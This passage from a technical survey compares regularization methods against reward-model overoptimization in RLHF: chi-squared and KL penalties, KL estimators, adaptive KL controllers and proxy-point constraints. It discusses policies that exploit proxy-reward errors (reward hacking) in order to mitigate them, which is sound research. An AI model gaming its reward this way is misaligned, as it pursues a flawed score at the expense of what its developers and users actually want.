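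If tails are light, something else must explain the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors depend on quality. In their example, the gold reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero except on responses with gold rewards between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has no heavy tail. Yet a proxy score of 10 is much more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from a response with a gold reward of 10, so selecting for very high proxy scores selects mediocre responses.

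### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence charges much more for raising the probability of rare responses. It is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E₀[(π/π₀ − 1)²] = E[π/π₀] − 1.

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself. In the one-in-a-million example, the ratio for the bad response is 10,000. That response accounts for almost all of the chi-squared divergence, which is about 0.01 · 10,000 = 100, compared with 0.08 for KL.

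The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound on the error. The rise in average error equals E₀[(π/π₀ − 1)(e − m)], which cannot exceed the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes:

E[e] − m ≤ √χ² · sd₀(e),

where sd₀(e) is the standard deviation of the error under the reference. This bound needs no assumption about tails beyond a finite standard deviation. In the example it gives √100 · 1 = 10, which is exactly how much the average error rises.

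The chi-squared bound is very loose at the divergences that reinforcement learning reaches. Because χ² is always at least exp(KL) − 1, a policy at 20 nats has a chi-squared divergence of at least 485 million, so the bound allows an error of at least 22,000 standard deviations. For a sub-Gaussian error, the KL bound at the same point is 6.3. Chi-squared therefore gives a useful guarantee only within a few nats of the reference. A chi-squared penalty may still be useful further out, because it strongly discourages extreme probability ratios.

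*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to direct preference optimization (DPO). Its method, χPO, replaces log(π/π₀) in the DPO loss with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀) and clips the difference in this quantity between the two responses. The new expression corresponds to penalizing KL plus half the chi-squared divergence. χPO keeps the KL term because a chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and DPO's step for eliminating the reward model then fails.

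If rewards lie between 0 and R, the χPO optimum multiplies a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, while the KL optimum can multiply it by about exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 11 and 22,000.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a case in which the reference gives half its probability to a safe response with reward 0.5, and 1/(2n) each to an excellent response and a worthless one, where n is the number of comparisons in the dataset. The dataset may well contain neither of these two, so the fitted reward model can rank the worthless one higher. DPO with a small β then moves much of its probability to the worthless response, and a β large enough to prevent this generally keeps the policy too close to the reference. With β proportional to 1/√n, χPO scores at most about 1/√n below the safe response.

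They compared the methods on Reddit summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The figures below are averages over three seeds, with standard errors.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
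| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

χPO tolerates long training and a small β far better than DPO. The best results of the two methods, however, differ by only 0.7 percentage points, well within the noise. Huang and colleagues also found that χPO stayed much closer to the reference at the same β, so part of its advantage in the lower rows comes from a stronger restraint. A larger β might have given DPO some of the same protection. The results support chi-squared as a safer choice when β is hard to tune, but they do not show that it raises the best quality that training can reach.

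### Regularizing where the policy ends up

In tasks with many steps, small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore measure the divergence between policies' occupancy measures, which are the distributions of states and actions over a whole run.

They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation ρ under the reference policy. After rescaling both rewards to a standard deviation of 1, one can split the proxy into ρ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²) to the proxy gain G. This gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the reference policy:

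( G − √((1 − ρ²)χ²) ) / ρ.

With ρ = 0.9, χ² = 4 and a proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.70.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments with five seeds each, choosing the best coefficient for each penalty. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Penalties on individual actions, whether KL or chi-squared, left the true reward slightly below the reference's −72,600. Penalties on the occupancy of situations and actions raised it to −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared. Switching from individual actions to occupancy therefore affected the true reward much more than switching from KL to chi-squared. In a pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on the occupancy of situations alone worked best.

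For single-response RLHF, the two ways of measuring divergence coincide because the whole response is one action. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this setting with a larger reward model as the gold reward. Training with no penalty reduced the gold reward from 16.37 to 9.16. The chi-squared penalty raised it to a median of 16.94, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across seeds, and the KL penalty raised it to a median of 16.81, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The chi-squared results were more consistent, but the difference between the medians is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs. The occupancy results may matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, where early actions affect what the model sees later.

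A refinement uses the fact that some of the divergence is simply the cost of raising the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, optimize for the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their lower bound on the true gain is

ρG − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²).

With the numbers above, it guarantees 0.77 instead of 0.70. Across five environments, Liu and colleagues obtained better worst-case returns than with the original occupancy penalty. Both approaches depend on ρ, which a developer can estimate only with some access to the true reward.

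### The misspecification objection

A more basic objection is that no divergence corrects the proxy reward. The 2026 paper *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that, for a suitable β, the penalized objective is equivalent to maximizing the proxy within a fixed KL limit. The paper proposes changing the reward instead. Its method minimizes the policy's largest regret over all reward functions close to the proxy. Regret is the policy's shortfall from the best policy for the same reward function.

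In a benchmark with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and a separate reward model as the gold reward, this method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. The benchmark shows that correcting the reward can help, but not that it works better than a well-tuned KL penalty, because none of these runs had a KL penalty in the loss.

Earlier theory offers a reply. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximizing a KL-penalized reward is the same as maximizing the worst case over a set of altered rewards. An imagined adversary subtracts an amount Δ from the reward of each response, subject to the limit

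E₀[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

The policy's average reward after any permitted change to the reward function is at least the value of its penalized objective. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) linked the regularized optimum to an adversarial reward. On this view, the penalty makes the objective pessimistic.

The worst alteration is Δ = β · log(π/π₀), which subtracts the most reward from the responses whose probability the policy has raised most. At the optimum, this alteration leaves every response with the same reward. In the example with three responses and β = 1, the adversary subtracts 1.44 from C's reward of 2 and adds 0.56 to A's reward of 0, so that all three end at 0.56.

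However, this protection is limited, because the adversary can subtract at most β · log(1/p) for a response with reference probability p. With β = 0.1 and p equal to one in a million, that is 1.38, far less than the error of 1,000 in the heavy-tailed example. The limit also depends only on the response's probability under the reference, not on whether the reward model is reliable there, so an excellent response and an exploit that are equally improbable have the same limit.

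*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses one coefficient to limit the policy's divergence and another to control how much to reduce a response's reward when its score is uncertain. If the belief about the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance s², the reduced reward is μ − s²/(2τ), where τ is the second coefficient. The paper sets the two coefficients equal for simplicity but notes that they need not be. The regret method also uses KL, enlarging its set of plausible rewards as the policy's KL grows. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality motivates this rule because it allows larger errors at larger divergences.

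### Reading KL from samples

Trainers estimate KL from sampled responses. Three common estimators, k1, k2 and k3, use only each sampled response's probability under the policy and the reference. The table applies them to two cases. In one, the reference gives two responses equal probability and the policy gives them 60% and 40%. The other is the earlier example with three responses at β = 0.25. The figures after ± are standard deviations for a single sample.

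| Estimator | Formula | Small shift (true KL 0.020) | Large shift (true KL 2.54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log(π/π₀) | 0.020 ± 0.199 | 2.54 ± 1.21 |
| k2 | ½ · [log(π/π₀)]² | 0.020 ± 0.004 | 3.95 ± 1.16 |
| k3 | π₀/π − 1 + log(π/π₀) | 0.020 ± 0.005 | 2.54 ± 10.16 |

The k1 estimator is unbiased but can be negative, and for a small shift its noise is ten times the divergence it estimates. The k2 estimator, which Coste and colleagues used, is never negative but overestimates large divergences. The k3 estimator, which is also never negative, adds π₀/π − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero over the policy's responses, so k3 remains unbiased.

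For small shifts, k3 is also much less noisy than k1, but for large shifts it can be much noisier. In the three-response example, the policy has almost stopped producing response A, which the reference favors. When A does appear, k3 jumps to 157. Trainers often apply the estimators token by token, where the ratios are usually closer to 1, so such jumps are smaller.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reduces noise in the KL estimate by computing the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response. In an experiment on controlling sentiment, applying the same idea to the gradient made training more stable, and the resulting models more often had the best reward for their KL. The experiment measured the tradeoff between reward and KL in training, without a separate gold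 reward.

An accurate estimate of KL can still produce the wrong update. The gradient of KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) · ∇log π over the policy's responses, where ∇log π is the direction that makes a response more probable. If the trainer subtracts k1 from the reward, the policy-gradient algorithm multiplies k1 by ∇log π, which gives the correct average.

If the trainer instead puts an estimator in the loss and differentiates it directly, the outcome depends on the formula:

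- k1 gives ∇log π, which averages zero, so the term adds noise but no restraint.
- k2 gives log(π/π₀) · ∇log π, which is correct on average even though k2's value is biased.
- k3 gives (1 − π₀/π) · ∇log π, whose average is the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π).

The error in k3 is largest for the responses that matter most for overoptimization. If the policy has made a response 10,000 times as probable as it was under the reference, the correct weight is 9.2, but k3's weight never exceeds 1. Using k3 in the reward doesn't solve the problem, because its average gradient is then the gradient of KL(π ‖ π₀) minus the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), and the two nearly cancel when the policy has shifted only slightly from the reference.

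*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) measured these effects for k1 and k3 in a small model of binary sequences, where the exact gradient is known. Only k1 in the reward gave an unbiased gradient, and k3 in the reward had the largest bias. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reaches the same conclusions about the estimators in the loss, and proposes combining the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. It adds that even k2's gradient becomes biased when the responses come from an older version of the policy, which happens when a trainer makes several updates on one batch.

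Because PPO and GRPO usually apply the penalty in different places, the same β can restrain the policy differently in the two algorithms. A controller that adjusts β is affected by both the noise in the KL estimate and the gradient the penalty produces. In the large-shift example, an average over 64 responses has a standard error of 0.15 nats with k1 and 1.27 nats with k3. If the penalty is k1 in the loss, raising β will not reduce the divergence, because the gradient of k1 averages zero.

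## Controllers that chase a target KL

With a constant KL coefficient β, the developer sets how heavily divergence is penalized, and the resulting KL depends on training. With a target-KL controller, the developer chooses the KL value instead, and a feedback rule raises or lowers β until the measured KL matches it.

### PPO's adaptive penalty

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* describes an early rule of this kind as an alternative or addition to clipping. An older method, trust region policy optimization, had used a hard limit on KL because no single β worked well across different problems, or even from the start to the end of one problem. The adaptive penalty keeps β but corrects it after every policy update. The trainer measures the KL between the old and new policies and compares it with a target:

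- if the KL is below the target divided by 1.5, β halves;
- if the KL is above 1.5 times the target, β doubles;
- otherwise β stays the same.

The thresholds are heuristic, but the results were not very sensitive to them. The initial β also mattered little, because the rule corrects it within a few updates.

Like clipping, this penalty limits each step but not the total distance from a fixed reference, so it can't stop a steady drift. Since KL behaves like a squared distance for small changes, 100 updates of 0.01 nats each add up to about 1 nat if their directions are unrelated, but to roughly 100 nats if they all point the same way.

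The 2017 comparison used seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. On each task, a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | none | −0.39 |
| Constant β | 0.3 to 10 | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Adaptive β | target KL of 0.003 to 0.03 | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Clipping | ratio within 0.1 to 0.3 of 1 | 0.70 to 0.82 |

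The best adaptive setting beat the best constant one by only 0.02, and 21 runs per setting may be too few to distinguish that difference from chance. The robots were also trained on the same reward used to measure their success, so the results could not show overoptimization of a proxy.

Clipping won the 2017 comparison with the KL penalty and became the standard form of PPO. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, show that a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective exactly. The coefficient is a step function that switches on when the probability ratio reaches the edge of the clipping band. On five simulated robot tasks, the two losses gave indistinguishable training curves. The methods compared in 2017 therefore differ in whether the coefficient depends on the sample or is shared across the batch. Developers can also combine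 the methods, as Ray's RLlib library does, according to a reply to andoma in the Ray forum thread *Tradeoff between*.

### The controller of Ziegler and colleagues

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set a target for the KL from a fixed reference model. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books, either with positive sentiment or with vivid description, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They set a target because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made the models hard to compare.

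Write κ for the target. After each batch, the controller computes the relative error and clips it:

δ = clip( (KL − κ)/κ, −0.2, 0.2 ).

It then multiplies β by 1 + g·δ, where the gain g is 0.1. The table shows the effect for a target of 6 nats.

| Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | Clipped error | Change in β per update | Updates to double or halve β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.20 | −2% | 34 |
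| 4.8 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −2% | 34 |
| 6.0 | 0 | 0 | none | – |
| 6.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +1% | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | +2% | 35 |
| 60.0 | 9.00 | 0.20 | +2% | 35 |

At 9 nats, β grows by 2% per update, so it takes 35 updates to double. The PPO rule would double it in one update if the KL were slightly higher. Because of the clipping, a policy at 60 nats gets no stronger correction than one at 9 nats, but the clipping also prevents a single noisy KL estimate from moving β by more than 2%.

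Ziegler and colleagues set the target to 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment. These runs used about 2 million responses in batches of 1,024, or roughly 1,950 updates. The controller can double β in 35 updates, so it had ample time to adjust. They also used a target of 8 nats in a test with a 124-million-parameter policy and a sentiment classifier in place of the human. They trained reward models on different numbers of simulated judgments, with five seeds for each number. Holding KL at the same target made the learning curves easier to compare, since a policy could not gain reward just by drifting further from the reference policy.

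A KL target set in nats per response is stricter per token for longer responses. The continuations had 24 tokens, so a target of 6 nats allowed an average of 0.25 nats per token. For a 240-token answer, the same target would allow only 0.025 nats per token.

For summarization, the team used constant coefficients, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They had scaled the proxy reward to a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's responses. If those scores were normally distributed, then under the earlier formula for the optimum, KL = 1/(2β²), a target of 6 nats would correspond to a β of 0.29 and a target of 10 nats to 0.22, while a β of 0.1 would correspond to 50 nats. The penalty may therefore have restrained the summarization runs much less, though their summaries were also longer, at up to 75 tokens.

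### The horizon parameter

Software libraries usually replace the gain with a ratio. In OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller*, an update multiplies β by

1 + δ · n/H,

where δ is the same clipped error, n is the number of steps since the last update and H is a constant called the horizon. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* documentation describes the horizon as a scaling factor for how aggressively β changes. A larger horizon makes the controller slower.

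In AgentScope's *trinity.algorithm.kl_fn.kl_fn module*, the function that updates β uses the batch size as n, so how fast β changes per response doesn't depend on how the trainer divides responses into batches. In version 0.11.0 of TRL, a widely used training library, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* started β at 0.2 and used a target of 6 nats, a horizon of 10,000 and batches of 128. With n equal to the batch size, β can change by at most 0.2 · 128/10,000, or about 0.26%, per update. At that rate, doubling β takes 271 updates, or about 35,000 responses, which is almost the same as 35 of Ziegler and colleagues' batches. A developer who copied their gain of 0.1 but used batches of 128 would get a controller that changes β eight times as fast per response.

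Other papers vary the formula. *ClaHF* (2026), which trains text classifiers with human-feedback methods, keeps β between a minimum and a maximum. *PowerGenie* (2026), a system for designing power converters, bounds β similarly and multiplies it by exp(α · (KL − κ)), where κ is the target KL and α sets how fast β changes.

### A KL target as a constraint

These rules can all be derived from a constrained problem. Suppose the aim is the highest proxy reward among policies whose KL is at most κ. The Lagrangian, which combines the objective and the constraint in one expression, is

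L(π, β) = E[r(x, y)] − β · (KL(π ‖ π₀) − κ), with β ≥ 0.

For any fixed β, the term βκ is a constant, so the policy that maximizes L is the one that maximizes the usual penalized objective. The coefficient β is the Lagrange multiplier. Solving the constrained problem means maximizing L over policies while minimizing it over β. The slope of L with respect to β is κ − KL, and a downhill step of size η gives

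β ← β + η · (KL − κ).

Writing the problem as minimizing −E[r] flips the sign of L, so the same update is gradient ascent on the multiplier β. The update raises β when the policy's KL exceeds the limit and lowers it when the KL is below the limit.

When the relative error is within ±0.2, the rule of Ziegler and colleagues can be written as

β ← β + (gβ/κ) · (KL − κ).

This controller is the multiplier update with a step size proportional to β, so β changes by percentages and stays positive. The exponential rule in *PowerGenie* adds α · (KL − κ) to log β, which for small errors is the same update with α = g/κ. The same construction can limit a quantity other than KL, such as the reward score.

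Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a "log-space proportional controller" because each change in log β is proportional to the error. The label is confusing because log β itself is then the running sum of all past errors, which control engineers call integral control. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) make this point about multiplier updates in general in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

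### Where a controller could gain

If β settles at some value and the policy reaches its optimum, the policy is the same one that a constant coefficient of that value would have produced. In the earlier example with normally distributed proxy scores, a target of 20 nats leads to the table's row for β = 0.158. Choosing κ instead of β changes how a point on the curve is specified but does not raise the curve. A controller can improve on the best constant coefficient only through the path that training takes, or on average by making runs more reliable.

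The path could matter because real runs stop short of the optimum. For the simulated sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward at each KL by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them. After 2 million responses, their policies were well below this optimum, and more training largely closed the gap. A controller could hold KL at the target during that extra training, so that the policy replaces changes that add little reward with changes that add more.

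However, the reward that increases is the one that training maximizes. In the sentiment test, the classifier defined the true reward. With an imperfect proxy, the improvement may not carry over to gold reward, and in the sweep by Gao and colleagues it did not. They tested only constant coefficients, so varying β in some particular way during training might still help.

The argument that a controller makes results more reliable is stronger. On the example curve, which peaks at 1.79 at 20 nats, two seeds with the same β that end at 10 and 40 nats would have gold rewards of 1.71 and 1.66. A controller that brought both to 20 nats would raise the average by about 6%, although neither run would exceed 1.79. The gain is small because the curve is flat near its peak, and it would be larger if the seeds were further apart. This calculation assumes that the peak is at the same KL for every seed. If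 seeds or reward models differ in how far the policy can diverge before gold reward falls, as model sizes seemed to in the entropy-bonus runs of Çağatan and Akgün, runs at the same KL can be overoptimized to different degrees.

A KL target also doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy under a constraint unchanged but multiplies the required coefficient by ten. A constant β tuned for one reward model may therefore be far too large or too small for another, whereas a KL target specifies the same divergence for both. The gains in their additive controller also have to grow with the rewards, so they scaled the constraint's gradient to match the size of the reward's gradient. Ziegler and colleagues' rule avoids most of the problem because each update changes β by a percentage. At 2% per update, raising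 β tenfold would take about 116 updates.

### Lag, overshoot and PID control

An integral controller reacts late. As long as KL is above the target, β keeps rising, so β is at its highest just when KL has come back down to the target. The excessive penalty then pushes KL below the target, β starts to fall, and the cycle repeats. The swings in β lag those in KL by a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees), which Stooke and colleagues treat as characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller.

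A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that at each update KL moves a fraction 1/T of the way toward the optimum for the current β. With normally distributed scores that optimum is proportional to 1/β², so raising β by 1% lowers it by about 2%. Let b be the difference between log β and its final value. For small errors,

δ′ = −(δ + 2b)/T and b′ = g·δ,

where a prime means the change per update. Eliminating b gives

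δ″ + (1/T) · δ′ + (2g/T) · δ = 0,

the equation of a spring with friction. It oscillates whenever T is greater than 1/(8g), which is only 1.25 updates at a gain of 0.1. If the policy takes T = 100 updates to respond, KL swings around the target with a period of about 141 updates, and each cycle is half the size of the one before. In a run of 1,950 updates these swings would die out. In a run of 200 updates, the final KL would depend on where in the cycle training happened to stop.

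The first swing is larger because KL starts at zero, far below the target. The controller therefore cuts β by 2% per update before there is much KL to penalize. If the policy takes 100 updates to reach 80% of the target, β will have fallen to 13% of its initial value by then, and restoring it will take about 100 more updates at the maximum rate. KL can overshoot the target in the meantime. Engineers call this accumulation of early errors windup.

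*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes the opposite problem, in which an initially unsafe policy makes the integral term rise sharply. To prevent this, the paper replaces the sum of past errors with a weighted average that gradually discounts old ones. However, once the error stays at zero, this average also decays to zero, so it can't sustain the penalty that keeps the policy at the limit. Setting a minimum value for β is a simpler way to protect against windup at the start of preference training.

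The standard remedy for oscillation is PID control, which sets the coefficient from three terms:

- a proportional term, which depends on the current error;
- an integral term, which depends on the accumulated error;
- a derivative term, which depends on how fast the measured quantity is changing.

Multiplying β by an extra factor exp(p·δ) adds a proportional term, which raises the friction in the spring model from 1/T to (1 + 2p)/T. With p = 1 and the other values as before, each cycle is about a tenth the size of the previous one instead of half. The derivative term responds to how fast KL is changing, so it can raise the penalty before KL reaches the target. Stooke and colleagues let it respond only to increases, so that it never slows a return below the limit.

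In tests on simulated robots that earn reward for reaching goals and incur a cost for touching hazards, integral control alone made the cost oscillate or overshoot its limit in most environments. A faster integral term reduced the oscillations but also reduced the reward, because the multiplier jumped between extremes. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillations and kept the reward high over a wide range of settings. A derivative term removed the overshoot.

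The proportional term gave the robots a better tradeoff between final reward and total constraint violations during training. That result does not carry over directly to the reward-KL frontier, because every violation during training may damage a physical robot. A language model that briefly exceeds its KL target harms nobody if it returns before training ends. Smoother control therefore mainly helps when runs are short, or when the policy finds an exploit while above the target and keeps using it afterward.

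### When the target is too high

A controller with a target KL lowers β whenever KL is below κ, so it can push the policy away from the reference, whereas a constant β only pulls the policy toward it. KL then rises to the target even if gold reward peaked long before. On the example curve, a target of 80 nats takes the policy well past the peak and leaves it with less gold reward than a target of 5 nats.

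In the earlier example with three responses, no policy can have a KL above 3.00 nats. A controller with a target of 6 nats would keep cutting β without ever reaching the target. If β started at 1, it would be below 0.02 after 200 updates. The policy would end up giving the padded answer almost every time, and its gold reward would be near zero.

The bounds on β in *ClaHF* and *PowerGenie* partly solve this problem. When β has a minimum, the target acts as an upper limit on KL, and the minimum penalty keeps a policy from diverging further when it has little to gain. The developer must then choose both a minimum and a target, and the minimum, like any constant coefficient, depends on the scale of the reward.

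Choosing κ well requires some knowledge of gold reward. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, provide an example of such a measurement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO, updating only small added matrices, and had a pool of language models compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. With several kinds of penalty, and with none, the win rate rose sharply with KL and then declined more gradually. It was highest at roughly 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, or 10 to 24 nats for a 200-token answer. The top of this range is more than twice the bottom, so choosing a target within it matters more than hitting that target precisely. Sun and colleagues kept β at 0.02 whenever they used a penalty, and did not test a controller.

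### Evidence and current practice

There is very little direct evidence that controllers reduce overoptimization. Ziegler and colleagues did not compare a controller with a constant β on the same task, so their results support using a controller only to make runs comparable. Human labelers preferred the style models trained with a KL target to the original model 86% to 88% of the time. The summarization models, trained with constant coefficients, mostly copied whole sentences, yet labelers preferred their output even to human-written summaries. The copying should not be blamed on the constant β. The researchers suspect that labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and training with a controller would still maximize whatever labelers rewarded, within the KL limit.

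A useful test would repeat Gao and colleagues' sweep with several KL targets and several constant coefficients, then compare gold reward at equal KL. If the points fell on one curve, the controller would only affect where on that curve training stops. Existing theory suggests this outcome is more likely. Kwa and colleagues' concern about heavy-tailed errors applies when a method holds KL at a fixed value.

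Developers have moved away from controllers. Version 0.11.0 of TRL used adaptive control by default. Version 0.12.0 replaced the old PPO trainer with a rewritten one (*Major and breaking changes*), which Lambert notes no longer had the controller. Hugging Face's current *PPO Trainer* has a constant β of 0.05 and no setting for a target or a horizon. According to Lambert, Open-instruct, another training library, also uses a constant 0.05. He describes modern practice as a return to a small constant β or to no KL term.

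Other libraries still include a controller as an option. nano-verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* documentation lists fixed and adaptive types of KL penalty in the reward, but the penalty is off by default. AgentScope's module has adaptive control off and a coefficient of 0.001. In the October 2026 version of verl's *Config Explanation*, the KL term in the loss is also off by default, with a constant coefficient of 0.001 when enabled.

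These defaults are weak evidence about whether controllers work, since TRL lost its controller in a general rewrite. But they are consistent with what a constant β can achieve. In Çağatan and Akgün's well-tuned penalized runs, which used no controller, KL grew quickly at first and then only slowly, though its growth was sensitive to the coefficient.

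## Coefficients set by reward, uncertainty or time

The KL at which gold reward peaks depends on the reward model, so a KL target alone does not identify it. Several methods therefore set the regularization strength based on the proxy reward, the reward model's uncertainty about a response, or the number of training steps so far instead.

### Proxy points

The proxy point is the proxy-reward value beyond which further increases lower gold reward. In the earlier example with three responses, it is exactly 1.0, the average proxy reward when β is 0.76 and gold reward is highest. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues proposed training until each reward reaches its proxy point and then holding it there, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023).

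Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. The proxy combined two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches the actual reply, counting synonyms as matches. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier assigns the generated line the same intent as the actual reply, such as informing or asking, and 0 otherwise. The gold reward averaged six other automatic metrics, three for overlap with the actual reply and three for diversity. They picked these metrics so that overoptimization would occur, and did not try to model human preferences. The experiment therefore tests how well a method controls a decline in gold reward that the design guarantees, and provides little evidence about whether people would like the dialogue.

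To find the proxy points, they trained policies on one reward at a time without a KL penalty. In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. The two rewards are correlated, so the best value of one depends on the other. They therefore fitted a surface to the gold reward as a function of both and took its highest point, leaving out regions with little data. No single run had reached that point, but it gave better thresholds than the two proxy points found separately. The main experiments used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

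### Minimizing KL subject to the rewards

The most successful variant, ξ-PPO, reverses the usual roles of reward and KL. With θᵢ for the proxy point of reward rᵢ, it solves

minimize KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E[rᵢ(x, y)] = θᵢ for every i.

The Lagrangian has the same form as for a KL target, with a learned multiplier ξᵢ for each reward:

L(π, ξ) = −KL(π ‖ π₀) + Σ ξᵢ · (E[rᵢ(x, y)] − θᵢ).

Each multiplier rises while its reward is below the proxy point and falls while the reward is above it. If a multiplier becomes negative, training lowers that reward. A second variant, μ-PPO, requires only that each reward be at least θᵢ. Its multipliers cannot go below zero, so a reward that overshoots θᵢ loses its weight, but only the KL term pushes it back down.

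With a single reward, dividing L by ξ gives the ordinary penalized objective with β = 1/ξ, plus a constant. Some constant β would therefore produce the same optimal policy, so the method can find the peak of the curve but cannot raise it. With several rewards, the multipliers also set the rewards' relative weights, and different weights lead to different curves. Even then, fixed weights equal to the final multipliers would give the same optimum, because KL is strictly convex and so each set of weights has only one best policy. Moskovitz and colleagues suspect that adjusting the weights and the policy together helps in itself. If so, the benefit comes from how training proceeds, not from a different optimum.

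They compared five methods, with five random seeds each.

| Method | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards, with a KL target | Below μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| PPO-SAT | Smallest squared distance from the proxy points, with fixed weights | Below μ-PPO and ξ-PPO |
| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum, with each reward at most θᵢ | Below μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, with unstable training |
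| μ-PPO | Lowest KL, with each reward at least θᵢ | Close to the best, but intent overshot its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Lowest KL, with each reward equal to θᵢ | Slightly the best at the end of training |

The PPO baseline used Ziegler and colleagues' controller with a KL target of 0.5, so this is a rare direct comparison between a KL target and another rule. Moskovitz and colleagues chose the baseline's reward weights from ten preliminary runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. They searched over the weights but not the KL target, so a better target might have narrowed the gap.

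Moving the thresholds of ξ-PPO by 10% in either direction lowered the final gold reward. With lower thresholds, the policy met the constraints sooner and improved faster at first, but leveled off lower. With higher thresholds, training put little weight on the KL term and pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. A 10% change is large here because intent scores in the runs that located the proxy points lay mostly between about 0.44 and 0.50, so a shift of 0.05 covers most of that range. By contrast, average proxy reward in the three-response example can go from 0.35 to 2, and thresholds of 0.9 and 1.1 both give a gold reward of 0.397, close to the maximum of 0.400.

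Fixed reward weights that work well for one training duration may also lead to overoptimization in a longer run. Moskovitz and colleagues tuned PPO and ξ-PPO for 128,000 steps, then trained both for three times as long, with three seeds. ξ-PPO, the constrained method, was more stable.

### The cost of finding the thresholds

The proxy points require repeated measurements of gold reward. To reduce the number of runs, Moskovitz and colleagues searched for the thresholds during training with the Nelder-Mead method, which needs no gradients. With two rewards, the search keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. ξ-PPO trains the policy toward each pair, and the trainer then measures gold reward. The search replaces the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two, and stretches or shrinks the triangle depending on the result. Each pair gets at most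 an eighth of the run, because otherwise most of the training would be wasted on thresholds the policy cannot reach.

One such run took 256,000 steps and performed well, whereas the preliminary runs for the other methods took 1.28 million. In one case the search converged to a local maximum. The paper acknowledges that the three starting pairs may already have included a good one, because the range of reachable thresholds was small.

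A developer who can measure gold reward this often could simply keep the best checkpoint. Moskovitz and colleagues reply that stopping early works poorly with several rewards, because each has its own proxy point and a training run reaches them at different times. This argument for the constraint doesn't apply when there is only one reward model.

### A re-test with learned reward models

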